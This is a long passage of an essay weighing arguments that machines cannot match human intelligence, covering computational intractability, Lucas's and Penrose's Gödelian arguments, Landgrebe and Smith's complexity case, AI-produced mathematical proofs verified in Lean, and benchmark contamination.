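A proof that one part of human behavior is hard to learn might seem easier to find, but it would not necessarily show that machines must fall short of people. People can carry out calculations whose results are meant to be unpredictable, such as encrypting a message with a one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers that the sender uses only once. Without the pad, no machine could predict the encrypted message, but neither could another person. Many other calculations would be much easier to learn for a machine that also saw the intermediate steps people write down, or the computer code for the procedure.

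One unlearnable part would not make the whole unlearnable either, because the theorem's standard is average performance across situations. A program that did well in 1% of them and guessed in the rest would still beat chance.

A valid proof would also have to cover learning methods designed for the problem at hand. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a good method has to start from assumptions that fit its data. Convolutional networks, for instance, suit photographs because the same patterns can appear anywhere in a picture. Researchers may never find the right assumptions for human behavior, but this has not been proved.

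The proof would also need actual numbers. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that complexity results are mainly about "limiting behavior", meaning what happens as problems grow without end. A method that takes 2^(n/1000) steps is exponential, but it takes about a million steps for n = 20,000 and about 10³⁰ for n = 100,000. To show that human-level AI is out of reach, a skeptic would have to show that the situations people deal with are already large enough to make the computation infeasible.

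The existence of people is another difficulty for the argument. Guerzhoy argues that if no physical process can feasibly produce human-level minds, then either P = NP or evolution succeeded through an exponentially unlikely accident. He finds the accident harder to believe than P = NP. A simpler conclusion is that producing such minds is tractable. This doesn't show that machine learning will work, because evolution took billions of years and did not learn from records of human behavior. Children are a closer comparison, since they learn language in a few years, largely from samples of what other people say. They start with brains that evolution has prepared for the task, but a skeptic would have to explain why engineers could not give a machine an equally good start.

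Even a proof that met all these demands would apply only to imitation, because the AI-by-Learning problem is to find a program that does what people would do. A model trained by reinforcement learning can find solutions that no person would have found, so a proof against superhuman AI would have to cover reinforcement learning too.

### Do hard problems make extra intelligence useless?

Another argument from intractability is that even if machines overtake people, it would not matter much. Gwern Branwen reconstructs this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* from essays by Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, and Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft.

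The argument starts from the claim that most important tasks are NP-hard or worse. If the time a task takes doubles each time its size increases by one, a machine that is a million times faster than a person can handle a task only 20 units larger. Solving slightly larger problems brings slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long run. The argument is attractive partly because hardness, unlike intelligence, has an exact definition. Keith Adams of the investment firm Pebblebed makes this point in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) and recommends hardness as a sturdier basis for judging what AI can do.

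Naam applied the idea to AI that designs better AI. Suppose that the work of designing a mind grows with the square of that mind's intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is only 70% of the AI's own level. Branwen answers that the AI could reach 100% by copying itself and go further by using more computers. Naam's example is an argument against runaway self-improvement. It assumes that superhuman AI already exists, since it starts with a machine twice as intelligent as a whole team of experts.

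Like combinatorial explosion, intractability limits people too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a passage that Branwen quotes, observes that machines would need only better rules of thumb than ours to surpass us. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that a human-level mind has to solve the frame problem, working out what changes and what stays the same when something happens. The general problem is intractable, but a machine wouldn't always have to solve it exactly. As Guerzhoy notes, Fodor did not claim that people do.

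In practice, people and programs often settle for an approximate answer. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. They have also found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, because the worst case seldom occurs.

Engineers can also change the problem. If a warehouse robot is worse than a person at recognizing where it is, the owner can put barcodes on the floor. Designers of self-driving cars can add laser sensors that measure distance directly, instead of matching a human driver's ability to judge it by eye.

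Naam's main example now counts against his argument. He cited the problem of predicting how proteins fold, which is NP-hard in general, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* explains that natural proteins are a small, regular subset of the possible ones and look almost nothing like the worst cases used to prove the problem hard.

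Myhrvold's example was mathematics. Since some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, he wrote, people who work on the hardest ones "need never fear for lack of work". Some problems are beyond any computer, but that doesn't mean people can solve them. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) gives an example from mathematical induction, a standard way of proving that something is true of every whole number. No general procedure can tell in advance how complicated an induction a proof will require. This limit applies equally to people and to automatic provers, which the paper described as "no better off than human mathematicians". The paper added that provers could not yet find the right induction by insight, as people do. Two years later, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for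 decades.

### When small advantages matter

Branwen also argues that a small advantage need not have a small effect, and uses chess as an example. The computation needed to look ahead in chess grows exponentially with the number of moves. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so a program that examined every possibility would need more than a million times as much computation to see two more moves by each player. The argument from hard problems therefore implies that a better player should gain little.

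Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882, the highest of any human player. In 2016 the best chess program, Komodo, was rated 3358. The rating system predicts the program's average score per game as

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−1.19)) ≈ 0.94

If we ignore draws, Komodo would win 94% of its games against Carlsen. Its chance of losing a five-game match, which means losing at least three games, would be only about 0.2%.

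Advantages much smaller than Komodo's also add up. Someone who wins 55% of games would win a match of 1,001 games more than 99.9% of the time. Similarly, if a shipping company keeps 3% of its revenue as profit and better planning saves it another 1% of revenue, its profit rises by a third.

This reply is strongest where rivals compete repeatedly and the winner takes most of the reward. Elsewhere, diminishing returns matter more. For example, if a city's planners shorten its bus routes by 1%, passengers save about 1% of their travel time, and a far more intelligent planner might not be able to shorten the routes much further.

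Intelligence also gains little in predicting chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the standard formula for how far ahead such a system is predictable:

T = (1/λ) log(δ/(Cε))

Here ε is the error in the starting measurements, δ is the largest error the forecaster will accept, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and C is a constant. Because of the logarithm, much better measurements extend the forecast only a little. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements 1,000 times more accurate would add about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only about 20 more. In the real atmosphere the gains would be even smaller, because very small errors grow faster than large ones.

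No amount of intelligence gets around this limit, because the missing information is not in the data. Ganguly suggests, as an illustration rather than a finding, that the same effect may explain why language models go wrong in long chains of reasoning. The comparison is doubtful, because a reasoner can check each step and correct a mistake before it grows, while a forecaster cannot check a prediction against the future.

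People can sometimes control a chaotic system even when they can't predict it. Branwen repeats a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. If a tiny disturbance can have large effects, a well-chosen push may steer the system with little effort. Controlling the weather this way may never be practical, but fighter jets that are unstable by design already fly because computers correct their course many times a second. A superhuman AI couldn't forecast a particular afternoon's weather a year ahead any more than a meteorologist can, but it wouldn't need to in order to outperform the meteorologist.

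## Do Gödel's theorems put human mathematicians beyond machines?

A computer could solve even an intractable problem if it had enough time. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that formal reasoning also has limits that no amount of time removes. From this, the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose concluded that human mathematicians can do something no computer can.

Gödel's theorems are about formal systems, which are sets of axioms, or starting assumptions, with rules for deriving further statements, all precise enough for a computer to check every step. An example is Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser proved a slightly stronger form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which is that every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic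 leaves some statement about whole numbers neither proved nor disproved.

Gödel gave every statement and every proof a number, which turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. He then constructed a statement, called the Gödel sentence or G, that amounts to "this system contains no proof of G". If the system proved G, it could also confirm by calculation that a proof of G exists. It would then have proved G both true and false, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

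All of this depends on the system being consistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its Gödel sentence G, so G is false. By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

In 1961 Lucas published "Minds, Machines and Gödel", which argues that the first theorem refutes the view that the mind is a machine:

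1. Every computer is equivalent to a formal system, in the sense that the mathematical statements it can ever establish are the theorems of that system.
2. If the system is consistent and includes arithmetic, the computer can't prove its Gödel sentence.
3. A human mathematician can see that this sentence is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something the computer can't, and is not equivalent to it.
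5. The same reasoning works against any computer, so no computer is equivalent to a human mind.

Lucas's argument would also apply to a faster computer. An engineer could add the Gödel sentence G to the system's axioms, but the enlarged system would have a new Gödel sentence, and Lucas could repeat his argument.

Most critics reject the premise that a mathematician can see that G is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam explained why in 1960, in reply to a similar argument in a popular book on Gödel's proof. Given a complicated machine, a mathematician can prove only that *if* the machine is consistent, then G is true. The machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would also have to know that the machine is consistent.

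People have good grounds for believing that simple formal systems are consistent. Mathematicians can use set theory, a stronger system, to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but a computer programmed with set theory can give the same proof. Lucas's argument requires a person to know that a system capturing everything the person could ever prove is consistent, and such a system might be as complicated as a brain.

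Experts have wrongly believed much simpler systems to be consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few logical axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the axioms led to a contradiction. W. V. Quine published a system in 1940 that Rosser showed to be inconsistent two years later. If Frege had applied Lucas's method to his own axioms, he would have declared their Gödel sentence true when it was false.

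Lucas replied that human contradictions are like the occasional malfunctions of a machine. People who notice they have contradicted themselves drop one of the conflicting claims, whereas an inconsistent system would prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Anyone who offers a machine as a model of the mind must therefore claim that the machine is consistent, and Lucas can use that claim to infer G.

But the person offering the machine may not know whether it is consistent. If Lucas accepts its consistency on somebody's word, his conclusion doesn't come from mathematical insight, and a machine that accepted the same assurance could also infer G. Correcting contradictions shows that people try to be consistent, but everything they would ever accept may still include contradictions that nobody has noticed.

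The philosopher C. H. Whiteley pointed out in 1962 that people have blind spots like the machine's. His example was roughly the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true. Everyone else can assert it consistently, but that does not make them better at reasoning than Lucas.

### Machines that make mistakes

Alan Turing had answered what he called the mathematical objection to thinking machines in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He accepted that for any particular machine there are questions it will answer wrongly or not at all, but replied that nobody had proved the human intellect is free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers themselves. He added that a person who finds a question one machine fails to answer correctly has not beaten every machine, since another might be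 able to answer it.

Turing said in a 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorems limit systems that never prove anything false. They don't place the same limit on a machine that guesses, makes mistakes and later corrects some of them, which is how people do mathematics.

Paul Benacerraf, a philosopher of mathematics, argued in 1967 that if the rest of Lucas's reasoning were sound, it would show roughly that a person who is a computer can't know which computer. A person might run on a program without being able to both identify it and establish that it is consistent. Lucas replied in 1968 that he had never meant to give a single proof covering all machines, only a method for refuting anyone who named a particular one. This leaves him without a reply to someone who claims that the mind is equivalent to some machine but doesn't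 say which.

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas. He believed that minds surpass machines, but in a 1951 lecture he claimed to have shown only that either they do or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve. More recently, Ganguly applied incompleteness to AI agents and concluded that no amount of computing power would let an agent verify every truth it can express. If human thought is a form of computation, people have the same limit.

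### Penrose's version

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The second book contains a version that does not require anyone to inspect a huge system and judge it consistent. It starts from a mathematician's confidence in her own methods:

1. Suppose that the mathematician's methods of proof are equivalent to a formal system F.
2. She knows that her methods are sound, meaning that they lead only to truths.
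3. If she supposes that she is F, she can conclude that F is sound, and that it stays sound with the extra axiom "I am F". Call the larger system F′.
4. A sound system is consistent, so the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. She reached this conclusion using only her own methods and the supposition that she is F. F′ includes both, so F′ proves its own Gödel sentence.
6. No consistent system can do that, so she is not F, whatever F may be.

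The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the mistake is to assume she knows her methods are sound, because this assumption leads to a contradiction even if she isn't a computer. The sentence "My methods will never establish this sentence" shows why. If her methods established it, it would be false, and sound methods never establish a falsehood. So if she knows her methods are sound, she can conclude that they will never establish the sentence. But that is what the sentence says, so her methods have just established it. Any reasoner that claims to know that all of its own reasoning is sound reaches the same contradiction, so the contradiction gives no reason to think that she isn't F.

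The logician Solomon Feferman found technical errors in Penrose's treatment of Gödel's theorems. Penrose accepted corrections but maintained that they left his main argument intact. Feferman also had a more general objection, which applies to Lucas as well. He agreed that mathematicians find proofs through analogy, trial and error, and intuition rather than by mechanically applying rules to axioms. But how they find proofs doesn't determine which theorems they can prove, and everything they ever prove might still follow from one set of axioms.

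Penrose considered the possibility that mathematicians use a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound. He thought it very unlikely that natural selection would have produced such a procedure, because our ancestors had no use for advanced mathematics. But they did have a use for general reasoning, which people could later train and apply to mathematics. Evolution also didn't need to make the procedure perfectly sound, and the mistakes in published proofs suggest that it didn't.

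Penrose's explanation is that the brain uses undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate. He has little evidence for this, and it would not rule out an artificial device that used the same physics. His impossibility claim therefore covers only computers, but if correct, it would exclude every existing approach to AI.

### From a limit in principle to a prediction

Even if Lucas were right, a computer's disadvantage could be tiny. It couldn't prove its own Gödel sentence, an enormously long statement about numbers that nobody would otherwise care about. It could still outdo every mathematician on every problem they work on.

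People have often drawn a much stronger conclusion, that machines will not do original mathematics. Myhrvold reasoned similarly, from what computers can't solve, that people working on the hardest problems would never lack work. Penrose thought a computer could not even imitate the outward behavior of someone who understands, so a long enough test would expose it.

Gödel didn't think his theorems ruled out machines doing mathematicians' work. In 1956 he wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about a machine that could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps. With such a machine, he wrote, mathematicians could leave their thinking about yes-or-no questions entirely to machines. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, mentions the letter in its coverage of one of three long-standing conjectures that AI systems proved or helped to prove in the autumn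 of 2026. Those results test the stronger prediction.

### The proofs of 2026

In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only in 2025. OpenAI described the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and asked outside experts to organize groups to study it.

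On November 20 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge chose the general approach, and Claude supplied some of the main ideas and did most of the work in the final stage.

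Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The problem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find determinants quickly even for large tables. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

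According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that an n-by-n table needs at least about 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. The paper's only listed author is Claude.

Both proofs end with a diagonalization, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Diagonalization means constructing something that differs from each item on a list in at least one place. Gödel used a related technique to build his sentence, so AI systems have now proved a limit on computation with a method similar to his.

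### How people know the proofs are right

All four proofs have versions in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step, so people only have to check that the definitions and the final theorem mean what they should. The Lean version of Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP is about 73,000 lines long, and that of OpenAI's is about 440,000.

Alpöge's original proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines long. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and checkers written by different groups in different programming languages accepted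 the proof.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind it and found no errors. By November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted this shorter version.

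Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they never accept a false proof, but that formal proof assumes set theory. The second incompleteness theorem implies that any such proof needs some outside assumption like this. Mathematicians believe that set theory is consistent because it is plausible and because nobody has found a contradiction in a century of use. They have no special insight that would let them do without the assumption, so their confidence and the checkers' guarantee have the same basis.

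### What the proofs refute

These results refute the prediction that machines would not do original mathematics. The models learned from human work, as every mathematician does, but nobody had written these proofs before.

A defender of Penrose might say that the models manipulate symbols without understanding them, but people don't yet fully understand the Riemann proof either. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the proof to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't prove them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves one essential bound unproved. People know that the Riemann hypothesis is true mainly because computers checked a proof that no person has followed from beginning to end, whereas Lucas imagined a person seeing a truth that a machine couldn't prove.

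The models also make mistakes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined an earlier OpenAI release that offered full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 major open problems. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of them. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen. A system that sometimes asserts falsehoods is the fallible kind of machine Turing had in mind, and it doesn't fit Lucas's picture of a computer that only derives theorems from consistent axioms. Like Lucas, it can also judge that a set of axioms is probably consistent and conclude that the Gödel sentence for those axioms is true.

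None of this refutes Lucas's argument in principle. Each of the four Lean proofs is a derivation from fixed axioms, and Lucas never denied that a machine could find such derivations. A machine could solve every problem mathematicians have posed and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence. The argument fails for the reason Putnam gave in 1960, which doesn't depend on what AI has proved.

The problems that AI hasn't solved don't support Lucas either. The biggest is now P versus NP, and people haven't solved it, so it isn't evidence that they can prove things machines can't. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow, who has written a book on the problem, doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Aaronson thinks one could come at any time.

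Better evidence for Lucas and Penrose would come from problems such as deciding which programs eventually stop and which run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program gives the right answer in every case. If human insight surpassed every program, one might expect mathematicians to keep settling harder cases without getting permanently stuck. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the question for the simplest kind of Turing machine with five internal states, a very small class of programs. The collaborators relied heavily on computers, and among the machines with six states they found some whose behavior depends on number problems that nobody knew how to solve.

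## Can a machine reproduce a mind that nobody can model?

Lucas and Penrose looked for something that people can do and computers can't. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue instead that nobody could ever obtain the program that a human-level machine would have to run. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), their book, sets out the argument roughly like this:

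1. AGI requires a machine about as intelligent as a person.
2. The only way to build one is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behavior.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain is a complex system, so AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and they don't think a machine could match even the general abilities of a crow. They say mathematics rules out AGI, just as it rules out a program that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop.

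They call a system "complex" if equations can capture its behavior only in part, and they count the weather, the economy and all living things as complex. Explicit equations can capture the behavior of what they call a logic system, such as a clock. Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book, lists seven features it attributes to complex systems. Their parts and boundaries change over time, the parts have different functions, and several physical forces act at once. A steady supply of energy keeps them from reaching equilibrium. They depend on their surroundings, they are chaotic, and they are non-ergodic, a term explained below.

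Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist and count language models among them. But they think intelligence needs the whole system, because drugs and diseases that disturb only part of the brain can badly impair thought. These effects show that brains depend on many of their parts, but a machine with a different design might not need a counterpart for each one. Even people can sometimes do without a large part of the brain, as the woman with no cerebellum did.

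### Ergodicity and learning from the past

A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. In an idealized bottle of still water, a single molecule eventually spends equal time in every part of the bottle, so its average position over time matches the average position of all the molecules at one moment.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one good round and one bad round together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over many rounds, a typical player therefore loses about 5% a round, because √0.9 is about 0.949.

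If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but the median player has 52 cents. A few lucky players hold nearly all the money. After 1,000 rounds, only about one player in 7,000 has more than $100, so the average predicts any one player's result very poorly.

Landgrebe and Smith see a similar danger in machine learning. Developers train a model to make few errors on past data and hope that it will also make few on new data. The standard theory guarantees this only if the old and new data come from the same fixed distribution, so that each kind of case keeps the same probability. They argue that human behavior and its environment are non-ergodic, so the data a model receives in use will always differ from its training data, and low error in training does not guarantee low error in use.

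But the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that the model will fail. Someone who learned to drive in Chicago has no mathematical guarantee of driving safely in Rome, but most of what they learned still applies. To prove AGI impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that too little carries over from old situations to new ones, no matter how a machine learns.

A non-ergodic process can also be easy to learn. In Peters's gamble, the rule never changes, and a program that watched one player for a few hundred rounds could work out both multipliers and estimate the odds. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this example doesn't generalize to real complex systems, which lack such regular patterns. Non-ergodicity alone is therefore not the obstacle, and they need separate evidence that human behavior is too irregular to learn.

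*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) argues that training on non-ergodic data necessarily produces the ability to adapt predictions to the record so far. Suppose somebody picks one coin from a bag of differently biased coins and flips it repeatedly. This process is non-ergodic because a long record of one coin doesn't reveal how the others behave. A network trained well on many such records learns to work out from the flips which kind of coin it has, so its predictions improve as the record gets longer. Each coin's bias stays fixed, though, so the result doesn't cover a world whose rules change partway through.

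### Could a computer simulate a brain?

The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, an idea now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. Ordinary computers can't perfectly simulate quantum systems in the strict sense Deutsch intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could.

Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) used this principle to argue against the book. A brain is a finite physical system that changes according to the laws of quantum mechanics. If Deutsch is right, a quantum computer could simulate those changes to any desired accuracy, so a computer could in principle do what a brain does.

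Landgrebe and Smith gave three answers in October 2026. They point out that the principle is a conjecture, and they say that modern physics doesn't support it, because physicists have good models mainly of artificial or idealized situations. Because the principle is unproved, it can't establish that AGI is possible. But Landgrebe and Smith claim that AGI is impossible, and they haven't shown that the principle is false.

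They also argue that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state that the simulation would need. They write that simulation in principle is compatible with "the in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". This is their best answer, and it is probably right about copying a particular brain particle by particle. But it makes their claim much weaker than the comparison with the halting problem suggests, because better instruments could at least reduce what people don't know about brains, while no improvement in measurement could produce a program that solves the halting problem.

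Finally, Landgrebe and Smith say that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment. But brains can't predict that environment either. An accurate simulation that received signals from cameras and microphones would meet surprises and respond to them as the original brain does. Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence, which an accurate simulation would also have.

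### Does building a mind require a model of one?

Rapaport had already objected that the book treats the lack of a known method as proof that none exists. He contrasts this with the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, which assumes a solution exists and derives a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such derivation. They say that modeling complex systems would take discoveries more far-reaching than calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such discoveries would never come. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

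Rapaport also rejects the premise that emulating the brain is the only way to build AGI. In his terms, a machine emulates a person if it follows the same internal procedure, and simulates the person if it gets the same results by any procedure. AGI needs only simulation, and since people differ widely in ability, the machine only has to perform within the human range, not match a particular person. He compares the book's argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

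Simon makes a similar point using hurricanes as an analogy. Meteorologists may never predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, someone could build another intelligent thing without being able to predict what any actual person will say next.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that they require a model to be "adequate and synoptic", not a perfect copy. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), a longer paper by Simon, explains this as accurate enough to be reliable where it is needed. But they set this standard very high in at least one case. Rapaport quotes them as saying that self-driving cars need "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof". Human drivers have never had that sort of reliability, and a self-driving car that had fewer serious accidents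 than they do would be an improvement even without such a proof.

The argument also uses the word "model" in two ways. Landgrebe and Smith reason that because computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, no computer can reproduce a system that nobody can model. Every program is a mathematical model in the broad sense that mathematics can describe what it does, but it doesn't have to be a model of a brain. A chess program can beat every grandmaster without being able to predict what any of them would play.

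Evolution is the clearest counterexample to the idea that making an intelligent thing requires a predictive model of a mind. It produced brains by keeping variants that worked, without a model of the result. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that evolution is itself a complex system, so engineers can't reproduce it in a computer. That may be true of the whole history of life, but engineers can still try variations and keep the better ones without simulating every organism that ever lived.

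People have also built many things that they couldn't fully model. Rapaport notes that the book's own examples of complex systems include steam engines and computers. Landgrebe and Smith might reply that a steam engine has a narrow purpose and that engineers can predict the few things about it that matter, such as its power. An intelligent machine would have to deal with situations its designers never considered, which makes it harder to test. That is a good reason to worry about its reliability, but a machine, like a person, can be intelligent without being predictable.

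People face the same changing world as machines, and Simon asks what it means to say that people cope with it. No one can reliably foresee a stock market crash, and the best tools for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If imperfect models are good enough to cope with the world, a machine can use them too. If they aren't, people don't cope either, and a machine could be as intelligent as a person without coping.

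Landgrebe and Smith can say that people cope without any mathematical model of their surroundings, as their remark about unprepared responses implies. If so, coping doesn't require such a model, and they need another reason why a machine would have to have one. They say that computers can only run models. This is true only in the broad sense in which every program is a model, and running only models in that sense doesn't obviously limit how well a program can cope.

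They could also fall back on the weaker claim, which Simon considers, that a machine must at least be a complex system itself. Simon doubts that this would exclude computers. A network's parameters keep changing during training. Training can get stuck in different places depending on where it starts, which makes it non-ergodic, and its path can be chaotic or nearly so. Even if nothing in a computer qualified, clusters of living neurons grown in a laboratory would.

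### Programs that nobody wrote down

Developers of a neural network choose a design, supply data and let an automatic method adjust the parameters until the errors shrink. They don't write down the procedure the network ends up using. Landgrebe and Smith think this doesn't help, because the people who invent the method can't make it produce a model of a complex system either.

*There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) gave more specific reasons for thinking that no machine could master human conversation in full generality. It argued that conversation doesn't fit any known type of mathematical model, that it varies too much for anyone ever to collect enough examples, and that speakers leave much of their meaning unsaid, so the words alone don't contain it. The paper concluded that machine learning could not be extended to cope with conversation. It also proposed a test for conversational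 machines, which is that they should discuss an open-ended variety of topics without requiring people to make extra efforts because they are talking to a machine.

Language models now come close to passing this test in typed conversation, and for many purposes they pass it. They don't need an example of every possible conversation, and Landgrebe and Smith were right that nobody could collect them all. If each of ten turns had only 1,000 plausible versions, there would already be 10³⁰ conversations. A network can learn to add pairs of numbers that were not in its training data, because it learns a procedure that works for them too. Language models must have learned similarly general procedures from training on conversations, since almost every long conversation is new.

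Landgrebe and Smith haven't changed their conclusion. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they wrote that machines can create only partial emulations of a mind, much as a forecast reproduces only some features of the weather. But unlike a forecast of rain, which doesn't make anything wet, a program that calculates a sum produces an actual sum. Rapaport argues that an emulation of thinking can likewise be actual thinking. Even if he is wrong, superhuman AI only has to do mental work better than people, which it could do without understanding anything.

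A stronger reply is that conversation "in its full generality" includes much that a typed exchange doesn't test, such as calming a frightened child or keeping a friend for years. Landgrebe and Smith also say that no training data could ever exist for practical intelligence, the unconscious skill that guides most of what people do. Records of this skill are scarcer than text, but a robot can create its own data by trying something and measuring the result, so the lack of written examples doesn't make the skill unlearnable.

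### What the case against benchmarks leaves standing

Landgrebe and Smith expect their opponents to cite benchmark scores, and much of their 2026 paper explains why these scores can mislead. The main problem is contamination, where test questions or answers are in the training data.

Their chief example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from real, public projects. Developers usually reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked, and the best models scored about 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would stop reporting these scores because of the audit described earlier, in which models from several developers reproduced some of the reference solutions from memory.

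The audit found faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems that a strong model had trouble solving. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. A model that failed those 82 and solved all the others would score 84%.

A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, includes private company code to limit contamination. Leading models scored roughly 23% on it at release, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the new problems are also longer and harder, so leaked answers explain only some of the gap.

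Contamination also affects tests of knowledge. When researchers hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, some commercial models could fill it in, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination. Using models to grade other models adds further errors, since the graders tend to favor long answers and answers with impressive citations or formatting.

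Companies can also choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Landgrebe and Smith report that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. If a company tests 20 equally good versions, and chance varies each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 19 points too high on average.

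These problems are examples of Goodhart's law, usually stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Landgrebe and Smith write that a flawed test doesn't show that a model lacks the ability being tested, and that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence without providing evidence that it is impossible. They also acknowledge that models achieve measurable, though more modest, results on tests designed to resist contamination.

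But they also predict that tests with fresh, unpublished material will show that machines can't cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training data. Read literally, this is already false, because a model solved 23% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, which it could not have done if it had to have seen the answers. The AI proofs of open mathematical problems are stronger evidence. Nobody had an answer that could leak, and Lean checks whether each step is valid, so an answer gains nothing by being long or well formatted.

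Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is a logic system. Its rules are fixed, and a machine can use a proof checker to find out whether it has succeeded, much as the rules of Go determine who has won. Their argument has always been about open-ended environments, where the rules change and success is harder to recognize. This defense is reasonable, and the proofs don't show that a machine could run a hospital. But Landgrebe and Smith would have to give up the broad claim that machines can't deal with anything new, and say which kinds of novelty are beyond machines and why.

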